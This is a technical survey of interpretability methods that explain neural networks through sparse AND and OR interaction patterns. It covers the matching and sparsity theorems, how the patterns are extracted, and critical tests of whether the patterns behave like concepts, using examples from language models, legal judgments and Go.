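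This approach began with *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's example, "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" together push a language network towards the meaning "calm down", and masking any of the three removes the effect. The paper arranges such patterns in what it calls a causal graph, where each pattern adds its effect to the output when all its words are present. "Causal" here refers only to the network's input and output, not to causes in the world.

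### The matching theorem

By the matching theorem, the output on any masked version of the input is the fully masked output plus the Harsanyi interactions of all sets inside the unmasked part:

$$v(S)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{\varnothing\neq T\subseteq S}a(T)\qquad\text{for every }S\subseteq N.$$

In the three-variable game, v(∅) is 0, and the nonzero interactions are 1 for {1}, 2 for {2}, 3 for {1,2} and 2 for {1,2,3}.

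| Unmasked variables | Nonzero interactions inside | Sum | Output v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 | 8 | 8 |

To prove this, we write the sum of all interactions inside S in terms of outputs. Each v(L) appears once for each set T inside S that contains L, with a sign that alternates with the size of T. For S = {1,2,3}, v(1) has a plus sign in a(1), a minus sign in a(12) and a(13), and a plus sign in a(123), so it cancels. In general, if S has d more variables than L, the signs add up to (1 − 1)ᵈ. This is zero unless L is S itself, so only v(S) remains.

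Ren, Li and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee that the explanation is faithful. But it holds for any function of masked inputs, so it would still hold if random numbers replaced the game's eight outputs. It also covers only masked versions of one input, and each input has its own list of interactions.

The length of the list could distinguish a trained network from a table of random numbers. With ten variables there are 1,023 interactions besides the constant, and random outputs would make nearly all of them large. If 50 are enough to describe a trained network's outputs, then those outputs have structure that random ones lack.

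### OR interactions

Some simple rules need a long list of AND terms. Suppose a network outputs 1 if either of two variables is present, and 0 otherwise. Its AND interactions are 1 for each variable alone and −1 for the pair, which corrects for counting the effect twice when both are present. An OR of ten variables takes 1,023 AND terms, with a value of 1 for those with an odd number of variables and −1 for those with an even number.

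Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, therefore add a second kind of pattern. An OR interaction contributes its effect when at least one variable in the set is present. In "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make the review negative. The formula is

$$I_{\text{or}}(S)=-\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(N\setminus L),\qquad S\neq\varnothing.$$

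In the two-variable example, the OR term for the pair is −(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 1. The OR term for each single variable is v(12) minus the output without that variable, which is 1 − 1 = 0, so one OR term replaces three AND terms.

*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) shows that swapping the masked and unmasked states of every variable turns an OR interaction into an AND interaction, up to its sign. OR terms alone can therefore also match every output exactly, though the list of terms is not always short. In the three-variable game, the OR terms are 6, 7 and 2 for the single variables, −5, −2 and −2 for the pairs, and 2 for the triple. These seven terms add up to 8, as the four AND terms do, but their absolute values add up to 26, compared with 8 for the AND terms.

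### The extraction procedure

A network may use both kinds of rule, so Li and Zhang divide its output between them. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose about ten input variables and leave the rest of the input unmasked.
2. Run the network on all masked versions, of which there are 1,024 for ten variables.
3. Split each output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that makes the interactions as small as possible in total.
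4. Allow each output to shift slightly, to remove noise.
5. Keep the interactions above a threshold, the salient patterns, and treat the rest as noise.

The third step introduces one adjustable number γ for each masked input:

$$v_{\text{and}}(S)=\tfrac12 v(S)+\gamma_S,\qquad v_{\text{or}}(S)=\tfrac12 v(S)-\gamma_S.$$

The AND interactions come from the first part and the OR interactions from the second. An optimiser then adjusts the γ values to minimise the total strength, Σ|I_and(S)| + Σ|I_or(S)|. As in the LASSO, penalising absolute values tends to set many terms to exactly zero.

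For example, suppose a network adds 3 when variables 1 and 2 are both present, and adds 2 when variable 3 or variable 4 is present.

| Patterns allowed | Nonzero terms | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| AND only | {1,2}: 3, {3}: 2, {4}: 2, {3,4}: −2 | 9 |
| OR only | {1}: 3, {2}: 3, {1,2}: −3, {3,4}: 2 | 11 |
| Both | AND {1,2}: 3, OR {3,4}: 2 | 5 |

All three descriptions are exact, but the mixed one is the shortest and states the rule directly. No description can have a total strength below 5, because the terms must add up to v(N) − v(∅) = 5.

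The noise allowance matters because small errors in the outputs add up in a Harsanyi interaction. An interaction among ten variables combines 1,024 outputs, so if each output has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the interaction has noise with a standard deviation of 32. Small irregularities in the outputs can therefore look like very strong patterns among many variables.

The group still uses the procedure, for example in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), but the settings vary between papers.

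### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, set out to explain why the list is short. Their theorem concerns AND interactions. It uses the average output with m variables unmasked, measured from the fully masked output:

$$\bar u(m)=\text{average of }v(S)-v(\varnothing)\text{ over all sets }S\text{ of size }m.$$

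The theorem has three conditions:

- **No very large interactions.** Every interaction among more than M variables is zero, where M is less than n.
- **Rising confidence.** On average, the output does not fall as more variables are unmasked.
- **No collapse under masking.** For some fixed p > 0, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)ᵖ · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

A network that only adds positive effects meets the third condition with p = 1, because half of the variables give half of the output on average. A larger p allows the average output to fall faster as variables are masked. In the three-variable game, the average outputs for one, two and three unmasked variables are 1, 3 and 8, so p must be at least 2.42. The game fails the first condition because the interaction among all three variables is 2.

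The argument then goes from averages to a count. Let A(k) be the sum of all interactions of size k, which is 3, 3 and 2 for the three sizes in the game. Because each average combines these totals in known proportions,

$$\bar u(m)=\sum_{k=1}^{M}A(k)\,\frac{m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1)}{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)},$$

where the fraction is the chance that all k variables of a given set are among the m unmasked ones.

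With two of the game's variables unmasked, this gives (2/3)·3 + (1/3)·3 = 3, as it should. The second and third conditions keep ū(m) between 0 and mᵖ · ū(1). The first condition leaves only M unknown totals, which the averages determine. Ren, Gao and colleagues conclude that each total is at most on the order of nᵖ⁺ᵟ, where δ is a correction that depends on the network.

A small total could still hide many strong interactions that cancel. They therefore define η(k) as A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute values of the same interactions. If R(k) is the number of interactions of size k with a strength of at least τ, then

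$$R(k)\le\frac{|A(k)|}{\tau\,|\eta(k)|},\qquad\text{which is of the order of }\frac{n^{p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta(k)|}.$$

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, put the exponent at 1.9–2.2 in practice. If the exponent stayed near 2, increasing the number of variables from ten to a hundred would multiply the bound by about 100, while the number of possible interactions would grow from about a thousand to about 10³⁰.

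### Counts in trained networks

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, with ten words from each sentence as variables. They also tested a small network trained on tabular data. The table gives average counts out of 1,024 possible AND interactions.

| Network | Salient interactions | Computed bound | Inputs with rising confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 198 | 89.9% |
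| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 293 | 84.5% |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 184 | 87.5% |
| Tabular network | 54 | 229 | – |

The counts vary a lot between sentences, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT-1.3B. Sentences that broke the second condition had more salient interactions (43–80 on average) than those that met it (29–51), but their lists were still short. The conditions are therefore not necessary for sparsity. A network that computes a single AND of two variables also has a short list, with one entry, even though it breaks the third condition because unmasking only one variable doesn't change the output.

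*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) extended the counts to newer and larger networks. It covers four image classifiers, several language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional shapes. The average number of salient AND and OR patterns ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, out of about 2,000 candidates for images and text and 1,000 for shapes, and did not change much with model size. In each case, the 100 strongest patterns reproduced the outputs on all masked inputs with an R² of about 0.997.

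The procedure used every masked input to compute the patterns, so that R² does not measure faithfulness on unseen masks. It does show that the weak patterns add little in these networks. A regression on single variables and pairs would be a natural comparison, since it needs only 56 coefficients for ten variables. If it fitted almost as well, the high R² would mainly reflect smooth outputs and would be weak evidence that the network relies on particular AND and OR rules.

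Networks can also have long lists. Ren, Gao and colleagues trained a small network on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, so the network cannot work from part of the string. It reached 100% accuracy on its training strings, and p was 9.9–19.7, compared with about 0.9–1.5 for the language models. They also list periodic functions, noisy outputs and ORs over many variables as exceptions. They argue that parity is not a typical classification task, and that a large OR, such as "any blue patch" for recognising sky, should count as one concept.

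### Gaps in the sparsity argument

The theorem does not show that training produces networks that meet its conditions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) defends the first condition by arguing that interactions among very many variables are usually overfitted patterns, which a well-trained network is unlikely to learn. That is plausible, but it comes close to assuming what needs to be proved. With 100 variables and M = 5, the first condition alone cuts the number of candidates from about 10³⁰ to 79 million. In the experiments, however, there were ten variables and M was 9, so the condition excluded only the interaction among all ten.

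The comparison between the counts and the bound is also less informative than it looks. By the definition of η, the ratio |A(k)|/|η(k)| is the total strength of all interactions of size k. The bound therefore means that the number of interactions above τ cannot exceed this total divided by τ, which is true of any list of numbers. The theorem is informative about networks only if δ and η stay within reasonable limits, and the three conditions do not ensure this.

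For example, suppose a network has ten input variables and its output is the square root of the number left unmasked. Confidence rises as more variables are unmasked, and the third condition holds with p = 0.5. But all 1,023 AND interactions are strong. Their magnitudes fall from 1 for a single variable to 0.35 for all ten, and their signs alternate with each added variable.

This function narrowly fails the first condition. Raising the output on the original input from 3.16 to 3.51 removes the ten-way interaction and leaves the others unchanged. All three conditions then hold with M = 9 and p of about 1.5, a value within the range measured in language models. All 1,022 remaining interactions still exceed 5% of the strongest. For size five, the bound at τ = 0.05 is 2,089 salient interactions, but only 252 sets of that size exist.

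The bound is so loose here because large positive totals at one size cancel large negative totals at the next. The averages stay small, so little can be learned from them about the individual interactions. η does not account for this cancellation between sizes because it measures only cancellation within one size.

Allowing OR interactions can greatly shorten the list. The original square-root function has 1,023 salient patterns with AND terms alone, but only 11 with OR terms alone: the ten single variables, at 0.16 each, and one OR among all ten, at 0.35.

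Zhang, Ren and Lou's newer argument covers both AND and OR patterns and drops the condition on interaction size. It still assumes that confidence rises as variables are unmasked, and adds a smoothness assumption that the gain from unmasking one more variable changes only gradually. They generated 10,000 random sequences of average outputs that meet both assumptions and computed a bound for each. They report the 95th percentile of these bounds, which holds for typical sequences but not necessarily for every network.

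The bound still has to be divided by a cancellation factor η, which was measured rather than derived. η exceeded 0.1 for over 96.6% of the language-model inputs and 86.9% of the image inputs. Dividing by 0.1 makes the bound ten times larger.

### The threshold, the noise allowance and the split

Three choices in the procedure affect how many patterns it finds.

| Work | Noise allowance per output | Threshold for a salient pattern |
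|---|---|---|
| Ren, Gao and colleagues | 4% of the output change for that input | 5% of the strongest interaction (10% for tabular data) |
| Ren, Zhang and colleagues | 2% of the output change for that input | 3% of the average output change |
| Zhang, Ren and Lou | 2% of the average output change | the same 2% |

(The output change is the difference between the original and the fully masked output.)

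These papers use different thresholds, so their counts are not directly comparable. When the threshold is relative to the strongest interaction, one dominant word can also raise it enough to exclude many other patterns, even if their strength has not changed.

Ren, Gao and colleagues reply that the threshold is reasonable because most interactions below it are exactly zero. They argue that an interaction adds and subtracts many outputs, which cancel exactly if the network has no such AND rule and would leave a tiny remainder only by an unlikely coincidence. But smooth functions often leave such remainders. In the OR description of the square-root function, the 1,012 terms below the threshold are all positive and add up to 1.19 of the output of 3.16. The R² of 0.997 is a better defence of the threshold, since it measures how much the discarded patterns contribute in real networks.

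Even a small noise allowance can greatly change the measured interactions. Shifting each output by 2% of the output change can alter a five-variable interaction by up to 64% of that change, and a ten-variable interaction by up to 20 times that change. The optimiser can therefore use the allowance to shrink interactions among many variables. This weakens the evidence for the first condition, because Ren, Gao and colleagues had already removed noise and allowed OR terms when they found that these interactions were close to zero in the language models. Their result shows that a description without such interactions fits the outputs within the allowance, but not that the network has none. It is hard to tell either way from measurements this sensitive to noise.

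*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that splitting interactions into AND and OR patterns also gives a sparser list than plain Harsanyi interactions. In the founding paper, Ren, Li and colleagues learned the baseline values to shorten the list. They kept these values close to the dataset mean, which limits how much the learning can change them. The matching is exact for any baseline, so it can't be used to check whether the optimisation has distorted the patterns.

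The split has a price, which is that the description is no longer unique. AND terms alone have only one exact solution, and so do OR terms alone. Together they have about twice as many terms as there are outputs, and infinitely many combinations fit. Minimising the total strength does not always decide between them. Take a network that simply adds two yes/no variables:

$$x_1+x_2=(x_1\text{ AND }x_2)+(x_1\text{ OR }x_2).$$

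Suppose two variables each add 1 to the output and do not interact. An AND pattern and an OR pattern of strength 1 each would give the same outputs, which are 2 with both variables present and 1 with only one present. Both descriptions have two terms and a total strength of 2, so the procedure could report the AND and OR patterns even though the variables do not interact. A second difference exposes the error, because it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. An analyst who finds an AND and an OR of similar strength on the same set of variables should make this check before interpreting either.

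Zhang, Ren and Lou accept that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible way to represent a network's inference patterns. They describe the method as projecting whatever the network does onto these two kinds of rule. The mathematics supports this description better than the stronger claim that the patterns are the network's own units of reasoning.

### A small number of chosen variables

Nearly all the counts come from nine or ten variables that the researchers selected. For the 2023 language-model tests, they chose ten meaningful words from sentences of at least 30 words. They discarded sentences where the model predicted a word such as "the" or where masking the chosen words changed its confidence too little. For the image classifiers in 2026, they divided an early layer of the network into 25 blocks and masked only the ten most active. For shapes, the variables were annotated parts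 such as a motorbike's seat and front wheel.

These choices are understandable, since 25 blocks would need 33 million network calls per image. But the parts of the input that are never masked still affect the result. If a chosen word interacts with one that wasn't chosen, the effect is counted in the chosen word's own score. Grouping pixels into parts also hides interactions, as shown earlier. So even if the list for ten variables is short, the list for the whole input could be much longer.

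Ren, Gao and colleagues reply that the choice of variables does not affect sparsity. They enlarged the parts of handwritten digits from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels, and the interactions stayed sparse. This is evidence about the size of the parts, but the theorem is about how the count grows with the number of variables. Testing that would require measuring the same inputs with, say, 8, 12, 16 and 20 variables. Newer work from the group does not yet settle this. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations* (2026) again finds that about 50 patterns per input are typically enough, but it also computes the interactions of every subset, which is feasible only for small n.

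Researchers in Berkeley provide evidence for longer inputs. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, 2024) reports that many real-world functions have few large Harsanyi interactions, mostly among few variables. In some examples, these interactions were up to twice as faithful as Shapley and Banzhaf values with the same number of terms. Butler and colleagues describe sparsity and interactions among few variables as observed properties of language models. On inputs far longer than ten words, ProxySPEX needed only about 200 Fourier coefficients to match the faithfulness of its full list of coefficients.

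Fourier coefficients are different from AND patterns, however, and a short list of one can require a long list of the other. As in the earlier four-variable example, a single AND can need many Fourier coefficients; *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) notes that an AND of d variables needs 2ᵈ. Parity needs few Fourier coefficients but a full list of ANDs. When every pattern involves only a few variables, a short list of either kind converts into a short list of the other. One Fourier coefficient on a set of five variables converts into at most 32 AND terms, so 200 such coefficients give at most 6,400, out of about 10³⁰ possible for 100 variables. This supports the group's view that short lists are common, at least for inputs with about half of their variables masked, where the Berkeley researchers measured the fit.

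## Testing whether the patterns behave like concepts

A short list of patterns that reproduces a network's outputs describes only one input, but calling the patterns concepts implies more. Someone with the concept of a wheel can recognise wheels on many motorbikes, shares the concept with other people, and can use it to tell a motorbike from a chair. Li and Zhang tested whether the patterns have similar properties.

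### Four tests

The researchers trained classifiers on tables, handwritten digits, photographs and three-dimensional shapes, and nearly all were over 95% accurate. For images and shapes, the variables were usually eight to ten annotated parts, such as a motorbike's light, seat and front wheel. The annotations let them compare the same set of parts across inputs.

| Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
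| Sparsity | Patterns per input above 5% of the strongest | about 20–80 |
| Transfer between inputs | Share of an input's salient patterns that are on a list of the most frequent ones in its class | over 60–80%, with lists of 30–100 patterns |
| Transfer between networks | Share of one network's salient patterns that are also salient in another network, for the same input | 50–95% (random patterns: under 5%) |
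| Discrimination | Share of inputs in a class on which a salient pattern has its more common sign | usually above 80% |

In PointNet, the pattern {light, front wheel, mid frame} raised the "motorbike" score on all five motorbikes shown, while {handle, front wheel, front frame} usually lowered it. The second pattern is consistent too, but it is hard to say what concept it would represent.

The second result is more impressive when the list is short. Eight parts have only 255 possible patterns, so a random list of 100 would cover 39% of them. With nine parts, a random list of 30 would cover 6%.

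Stronger patterns transferred better between networks. For two VGG-13 networks trained on digits, 61% of the patterns transferred at the usual 5% threshold. This rose to 95% when Li and Zhang counted only the first network's patterns that were more than 30% as strong as its strongest, while keeping the second network's threshold at 5%.

The comparison with random patterns is too easy to beat because the random patterns are drawn from sets of all sizes. Suppose two networks each have 40 salient patterns among ten variables. Random lists would overlap by about 4%. If all the patterns involved at most three variables, there would be only 175 candidates and the chance overlap would be 23%. The measured overlap is still well above that, but it counts a pattern as shared even if the pattern raises the score in one network and lowers it in the other.

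The discrimination score also needs a baseline. It can't fall below 50%, and a pattern with random signs on ten inputs would score about 62% on average. More importantly, it uses inputs from only one class, so a pattern that raised the network's "motorbike" output for motorbikes and chairs alike would get a perfect discrimination score.

A function with no knowledge of the classes can pass all four tests. The earlier example, which outputs the square root of the number of unmasked variables, has only 11 salient patterns out of 1,023 when described with OR terms. These patterns are always positive, and they are the same for every input and in any other network that computes this function. An accurate classifier must do more than this, but part of its response to masking could be equally generic. Running the tests on inputs from other classes would show how many of the patterns are specific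 to one class.

### Noisy data and shortcuts

Unlike the matching theorem, these tests can fail. Li and Zhang trained networks to predict indoor location from wireless signals, giving random labels to a growing share of the training examples. As that share grew, the list of frequent patterns covered fewer of each input's patterns, and the signs became less consistent. Adding random noise to the inputs had a similar effect. The patterns still add up to the output in such networks, so transfer provides information that the theorem does not.

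In a third experiment, they recoloured photographs so that all birds were blue and all backgrounds red. Networks trained on these images were 100% accurate, but patterns among several parts made up only a small share of the total strength. The method's result is sensible here, because colour alone was enough to classify any patch, so there was little need to learn combinations.

Li and Zhang conclude that trained networks usually have sparse, transferable and discriminative patterns. They add that it is still hard to call the patterns an essential explanation of a network.

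### Patterns shared by several networks

The split into AND and OR parts is not unique, so the extracted patterns can depend on where the optimiser starts. Lu Chen, Siyu Lou and colleagues measured this dependence in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*. They ran the extraction twice on the same network and sentence, changing only the starting values of the adjustable numbers γ that set the split. They then compared the two runs' 100 strongest patterns of each kind.

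| Network | Overlap of AND patterns | Overlap of OR patterns |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

If the sentence had ten variables, as most in these experiments did, two random lists of 100 patterns would overlap by about 10%. The result for AND patterns in BERT-base is therefore close to chance. Lists this long probably include many weak patterns, which makes the overlap look worse, but in the example shown even the five strongest patterns differed.

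The proposed remedy is to extract patterns from several networks at once. For every set of variables S, the method penalises the strongest effect found in any of the networks:

$$\min_{\gamma}\;\sum_{S}\Bigl(\max_i|I^{(i)}_{\text{and}}(S)|+\max_i|I^{(i)}_{\text{or}}(S)|\Bigr)+\alpha\sum_i\sum_S\Bigl(|I^{(i)}_{\text{and}}(S)|+|I^{(i)}_{\text{or}}(S)|\Bigr).$$

Here i indexes the networks, and α is between 0 and 1. If one network has a pattern of strength 3, the others can have the same pattern at up to that strength without increasing the first sum. The second sum keeps the method from filling the lists with redundant patterns. The networks also share a common part of γ, and each network's γ can differ from it by up to half of that network's average output change.

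For one example sentence, BERT-base and BERT-large shared 25 of their 50 strongest patterns with the joint method, and 16 when patterns were extracted from each network separately. Larger language models, such as LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, had more patterns in common than the two BERT models did, and the joint method made less difference for them.

Some of this agreement reflects real similarity between the networks, but the method creates the rest. Removing disagreements that come only from arbitrary splits is justified, but the method can also make different networks look more alike than they are. Suppose network A adds 1 for each of two yes/no variables that is present, while network B outputs 2 if at least one of them is present.

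| Description of A | Description of B | First sum of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate effects of 1 | OR of 2 | 4 |
| AND of 1 and OR of 1 | OR of 2 | 3 |

As shown earlier, the two descriptions of A are equivalent and have the same total strength, so the α term is the same in both rows. The joint method selects the second row and returns an OR pattern shared by both networks, even though A has no interaction.

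The penalty also appears to affect how much the networks agree. When Lu Chen and colleagues raised α, which weakens the relative reward for sharing, the networks had fewer patterns in common. The method can create only limited agreement, since each network's patterns must still reproduce its own outputs. A useful control would be to apply the method to one normal network and one trained on random labels. Only agreement above the level found in that pair would be evidence of common knowledge.

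### Legal judgments and the axe-and-shovel case

Researchers can also test the patterns by checking whether they make sense to experts in the subject. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), also from Quanshi Zhang's group, did this with criminal and human-rights cases. It covered two general language models (Qwen2.5-14B and a DeepSeek model of the same size) and two trained for law (SaulLM-7B for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese). For each task, the researchers analysed 100 random cases, and two senior legal experts chose ten informative phrases per case as variables.

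Sixteen legal experts and volunteers then sorted the phrases into three groups by majority vote. *Relevant* phrases are direct reasons for the judgment, *irrelevant* phrases are not (the time of day, for example), and *forbidden* phrases are misleading, for example because they describe what someone else did. An AND pattern counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. An OR pattern counts in proportion to its share of relevant phrases, so an OR of one relevant and one irrelevant phrase is half reliable. The final score is the share of the salient patterns' total strength that is reliable.

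By this measure, over half of the interaction effects were unreliable, even when the models' judgments were correct. The share varied a lot between cases. In a case where Andy's punch put Bob into a coma, about 77% of the effects were reliable in both legal models. Most of the unreliable effects in that case came from phrases about feelings, such as "dissatisfaction".

In the main example, Andy and Bob argue with Charlie one morning. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, injuring him slightly. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. SaulLM correctly labeled Andy's act "Assault", and BAI-Law labeled it "Intentional Injury", which is correct under Chinese law. The table shows some of the effects on these answers.

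| Pattern | Label | SaulLM | BAI-Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | relevant | +0.47 | +0.33 |
| "bit" | relevant | +0.33 | +0.17 |
| "bit" OR "slightly injured" | relevant | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| "death" | forbidden | −1.04 | −0.43 |
| "with a shovel" | forbidden | +0.93 | – |
| "injuring" | forbidden | +0.19 | – |
| **Reliable share of all effects** | | **41.5%** | **44.5%** |

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* concludes that SaulLM tends to associate striking words, such as names of weapons, with a verdict instead of working out who did what. The large effect of "with a shovel" fits this explanation.

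A network that gave every phrase the same separate effect would score 40%, because four of the ten phrases are relevant. The legal models score barely higher, which supports the criticism of them. But the score also depends on how many phrases the annotators mark as relevant, so "over half unreliable" can't be interpreted without this baseline.

The labels are also debatable. Andy and Bob are co-defendants, and in many legal systems one person's acts can affect another's liability when they act together. A careful lawyer who saw only fragments of the text might be less sure of "assault" after reading that the victim died.

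A second example replaces words instead of masking them. In the original text, two men with a knife rob Andy, a judge, and SaulLM's answer is "Robbery". The answer changes to "Not mentioned" when Andy is a volunteer or a programmer, but stays the same when he is a lawyer or a policeman. The outputs alone show that the victim's occupation affects the answer.

The patterns help locate the effect. The value of one pattern, which combines the occupation with "a day's work" and "belongings", fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when "volunteer" replaced "judge". However, the scoring rule can miss the bias it is meant to reveal. It counts this pattern as reliable because "belongings" is relevant and an occupation is classed as irrelevant rather than forbidden.

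### Shapes on a Go board

*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* studies a network that plays better than people, who hope to learn from it, whereas in law people already know what the right reasons look like. The network estimates each side's chance of winning in KataGo, a free Go program that has beaten top players. The variables are ten stones, five of each colour, and the output is the log-odds that White wins. Masking a stone means taking it off the board while all other stones stay in place.

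Removing stones causes a problem specific to Go, because many masked boards have far more stones of one colour, whereas real games have similar numbers of each. On these boards, the network's score levels off near its extreme, which produces many large patterns that have little to do with particular shapes. To reduce them, the researchers subtracted a learned correction that depends only on the difference between the numbers of white and black stones. They could also add a heavier penalty for patterns of six to ten stones. After the revision, more than 90% of the interactions were small, compared with 80–85% before.

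This still left 100–250 patterns per board, too many for a lesson. The researchers therefore looked for groups of stones that recur in many patterns, and annotated 50 such groups with guidance from professional players. Each group T gets the score

$$\varphi(T)=\sum_{S\supseteq T}\frac{|T|}{|S|}\bigl[I_{\text{and}}(S)+I_{\text{or}}(S)\bigr],$$

which gives the group its proportional share of every pattern that contains all of its stones. A positive score favours White.

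Some scores matched the players' understanding. In one game, stones 2, 3 and 8 scored higher as a group without stone 1 than with it, and the players agreed that stone 1 was a low-value move. Other scores puzzled them. In another game, stones 6, 7 and 8 scored +1.00 for White, but stones 3, 6 and 7 scored −1.15.

The formula does not quite support the first interpretation. Suppose stones 2, 3 and 8 together add 3 to White's score and stone 1 separately adds 1. The group of three then scores 3, but the group of four scores 0 because no pattern contains all four stones, even though stone 1 helps White. A lower score for the larger group means that its stones have less of a joint effect, not that the extra stone is a bad move.

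The players were also co-authors, and they could see the scores when they interpreted the shapes. In a stronger test, other professionals would predict the sign of each score before seeing it. For the puzzling shapes, one could change a stone's position in an otherwise normal game and let the full program play on. The evidence so far consists of the players' comments and doesn't include a test of whether anyone plays better after studying the shapes.

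### Patterns that change with the prompt

If a pattern represents a concept, trivial formatting changes should not change it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, which researchers at Tongji University published in 2026, tested this on 50 open language models. The inputs were multiple-choice questions, and the variables were the words of the question and its options. Each question appeared in five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators.

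In one example, a model had to say which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" switched its choice from the correct option to a wrong one. The pattern {lay, eggs} hardly changed (0.62 to 0.61), while {NOT, lay, eggs, dogs} fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Across all questions whose answer changed between two templates, about half of the salient patterns reversed sign. Another 43–47% kept their sign but more than doubled or more than halved in strength, and only 3–7% were stable. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the salient patterns were unstable in the case studies, and most were unstable over the full data.

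The study summarises this with a sensitivity score, which divides the difference between a pattern's two effects by their average absolute size. A pattern whose effect doubles scores 0.67, and one whose effect reverses sign or disappears scores 2, the maximum. Model averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. An effect that grows about 4.5-fold would score 1.27. Sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples. It was higher in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each input. Patterns involving few words were the most stable.

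These results look very different from the high transfer between Li and Zhang's networks. The stricter measure probably explains part of the gap, since it counts changes in sign and size, while Li and Zhang's measure checks only whether the same set of variables is salient.

The extraction may explain another part of the instability. The Tongji researchers also split outputs into AND and OR parts, and in the BERT experiments two extractions from the same network gave very different lists of patterns. Without a control that extracts the patterns twice with exactly the same prompt but different starting values, we can't tell how much of the instability comes from the language models. The comparisons between models are more trustworthy, as long as the extraction is about equally unstable for all of them.

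### The dispute over the word "concept"

Lu Chen and colleagues say that no accepted definition of a network's concepts exists, because nobody can define human concepts mathematically. They propose to treat interactions as a network's symbolic units "if we ignore cognitive issues", and require only that a few patterns reproduce the network's outputs on all masked versions of the input.

Some of the published criticism comes from the group itself. Li and Zhang raise the possibility that such patterns are a "mathematical game without clear meanings". Lu Chen and colleagues go further, arguing that sparsity and matching are not enough. In their view, a pattern that appears in only one network is not a faithful concept, even if it helps to reproduce the outputs. However, this standard could exclude something true that a better network learned and the others missed.

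Requiring concepts to mean something to people would be a poor test of the method, as the legal and Go studies show. When patterns conflict with human judgment, the researchers conclude in law that the network reasons badly, but in Go they hope to have found new knowledge. Both conclusions assume that the patterns correctly describe the network, so neither can be evidence that they do. Requiring human meaning would also rule out any concept that people don't yet have, which is a good reason for the group to set cognitive questions aside.

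A second possible requirement is that the patterns not depend on the masking scheme. As an earlier example showed, a single product can appear as one pattern or as several terms, depending on the baseline values. If a concept belongs to the network, it should still appear when the baseline changes from, say, zero to the dataset mean. Li and Zhang used one baseline for each dataset, so their four tests don't address this. Researchers could test it with a small change to Li and Zhang's measure of transfer between networks, by extracting the patterns from one network under two baselines and reporting the share that is salient in both, with the same sign.

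The most demanding requirement is that a pattern match a mechanism inside the network. Other research on concepts looks inside the network directly, for example for hidden features that correspond to something people recognise. AND and OR patterns are computed only from outputs, so two networks with the same outputs on every masked input have the same possible patterns, even if they produce those outputs differently. To show that {green, hand} is a unit of a network's reasoning, one would need to find and switch off a part of the network that responds when both words are present. The pattern's effect should then disappear, while the separate effects of "green" and "hand" and most other patterns stay the same. HarsanyiNet would pass this test because its designers built it that way, but for an ordinary network this has to be shown by experiment.

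## Interaction size, training and generalisation

Researchers also judge a network as a whole by how many variables each of its interactions involves. A combination of two image patches may well recur in new images, but a combination of eight may fit only the training image it came from. If so, a network that relies on large interactions has probably overfitted, meaning it has learned details of its training data that don't hold for new data. Most of the work on this question comes from Quanshi Zhang and his co-workers.

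### Two meanings of "order"

These papers use the word "order" for two different quantities. In work on AND and OR patterns, it is the number of variables in the interacting set, so {never, fails} has order 2. This is the interaction size. In work on "multi-order interactions", the interacting set is always a pair, and the order is the number of *other* variables left unmasked while the pair is measured. We can call this the context size, m:

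$$I^{(m)}(i,j)=\text{average of }\Delta_{ij}v(T)\text{ over all }T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}\text{ with }|T|=m.$$

In the three-variable game, the interaction between variables 1 and 2 is 3 when variable 3 is absent and 5 when it is present. Averaging over these two context sizes gives the Shapley interaction index, which is 4.

The two quantities are related, because a larger context can bring in larger Harsanyi interactions:

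$$I^{(m)}(i,j)=\sum_{R\supseteq\{i,j\}}a(R)\,\binom{m}{|R|-2}\Big/\binom{n-2}{|R|-2}.$$

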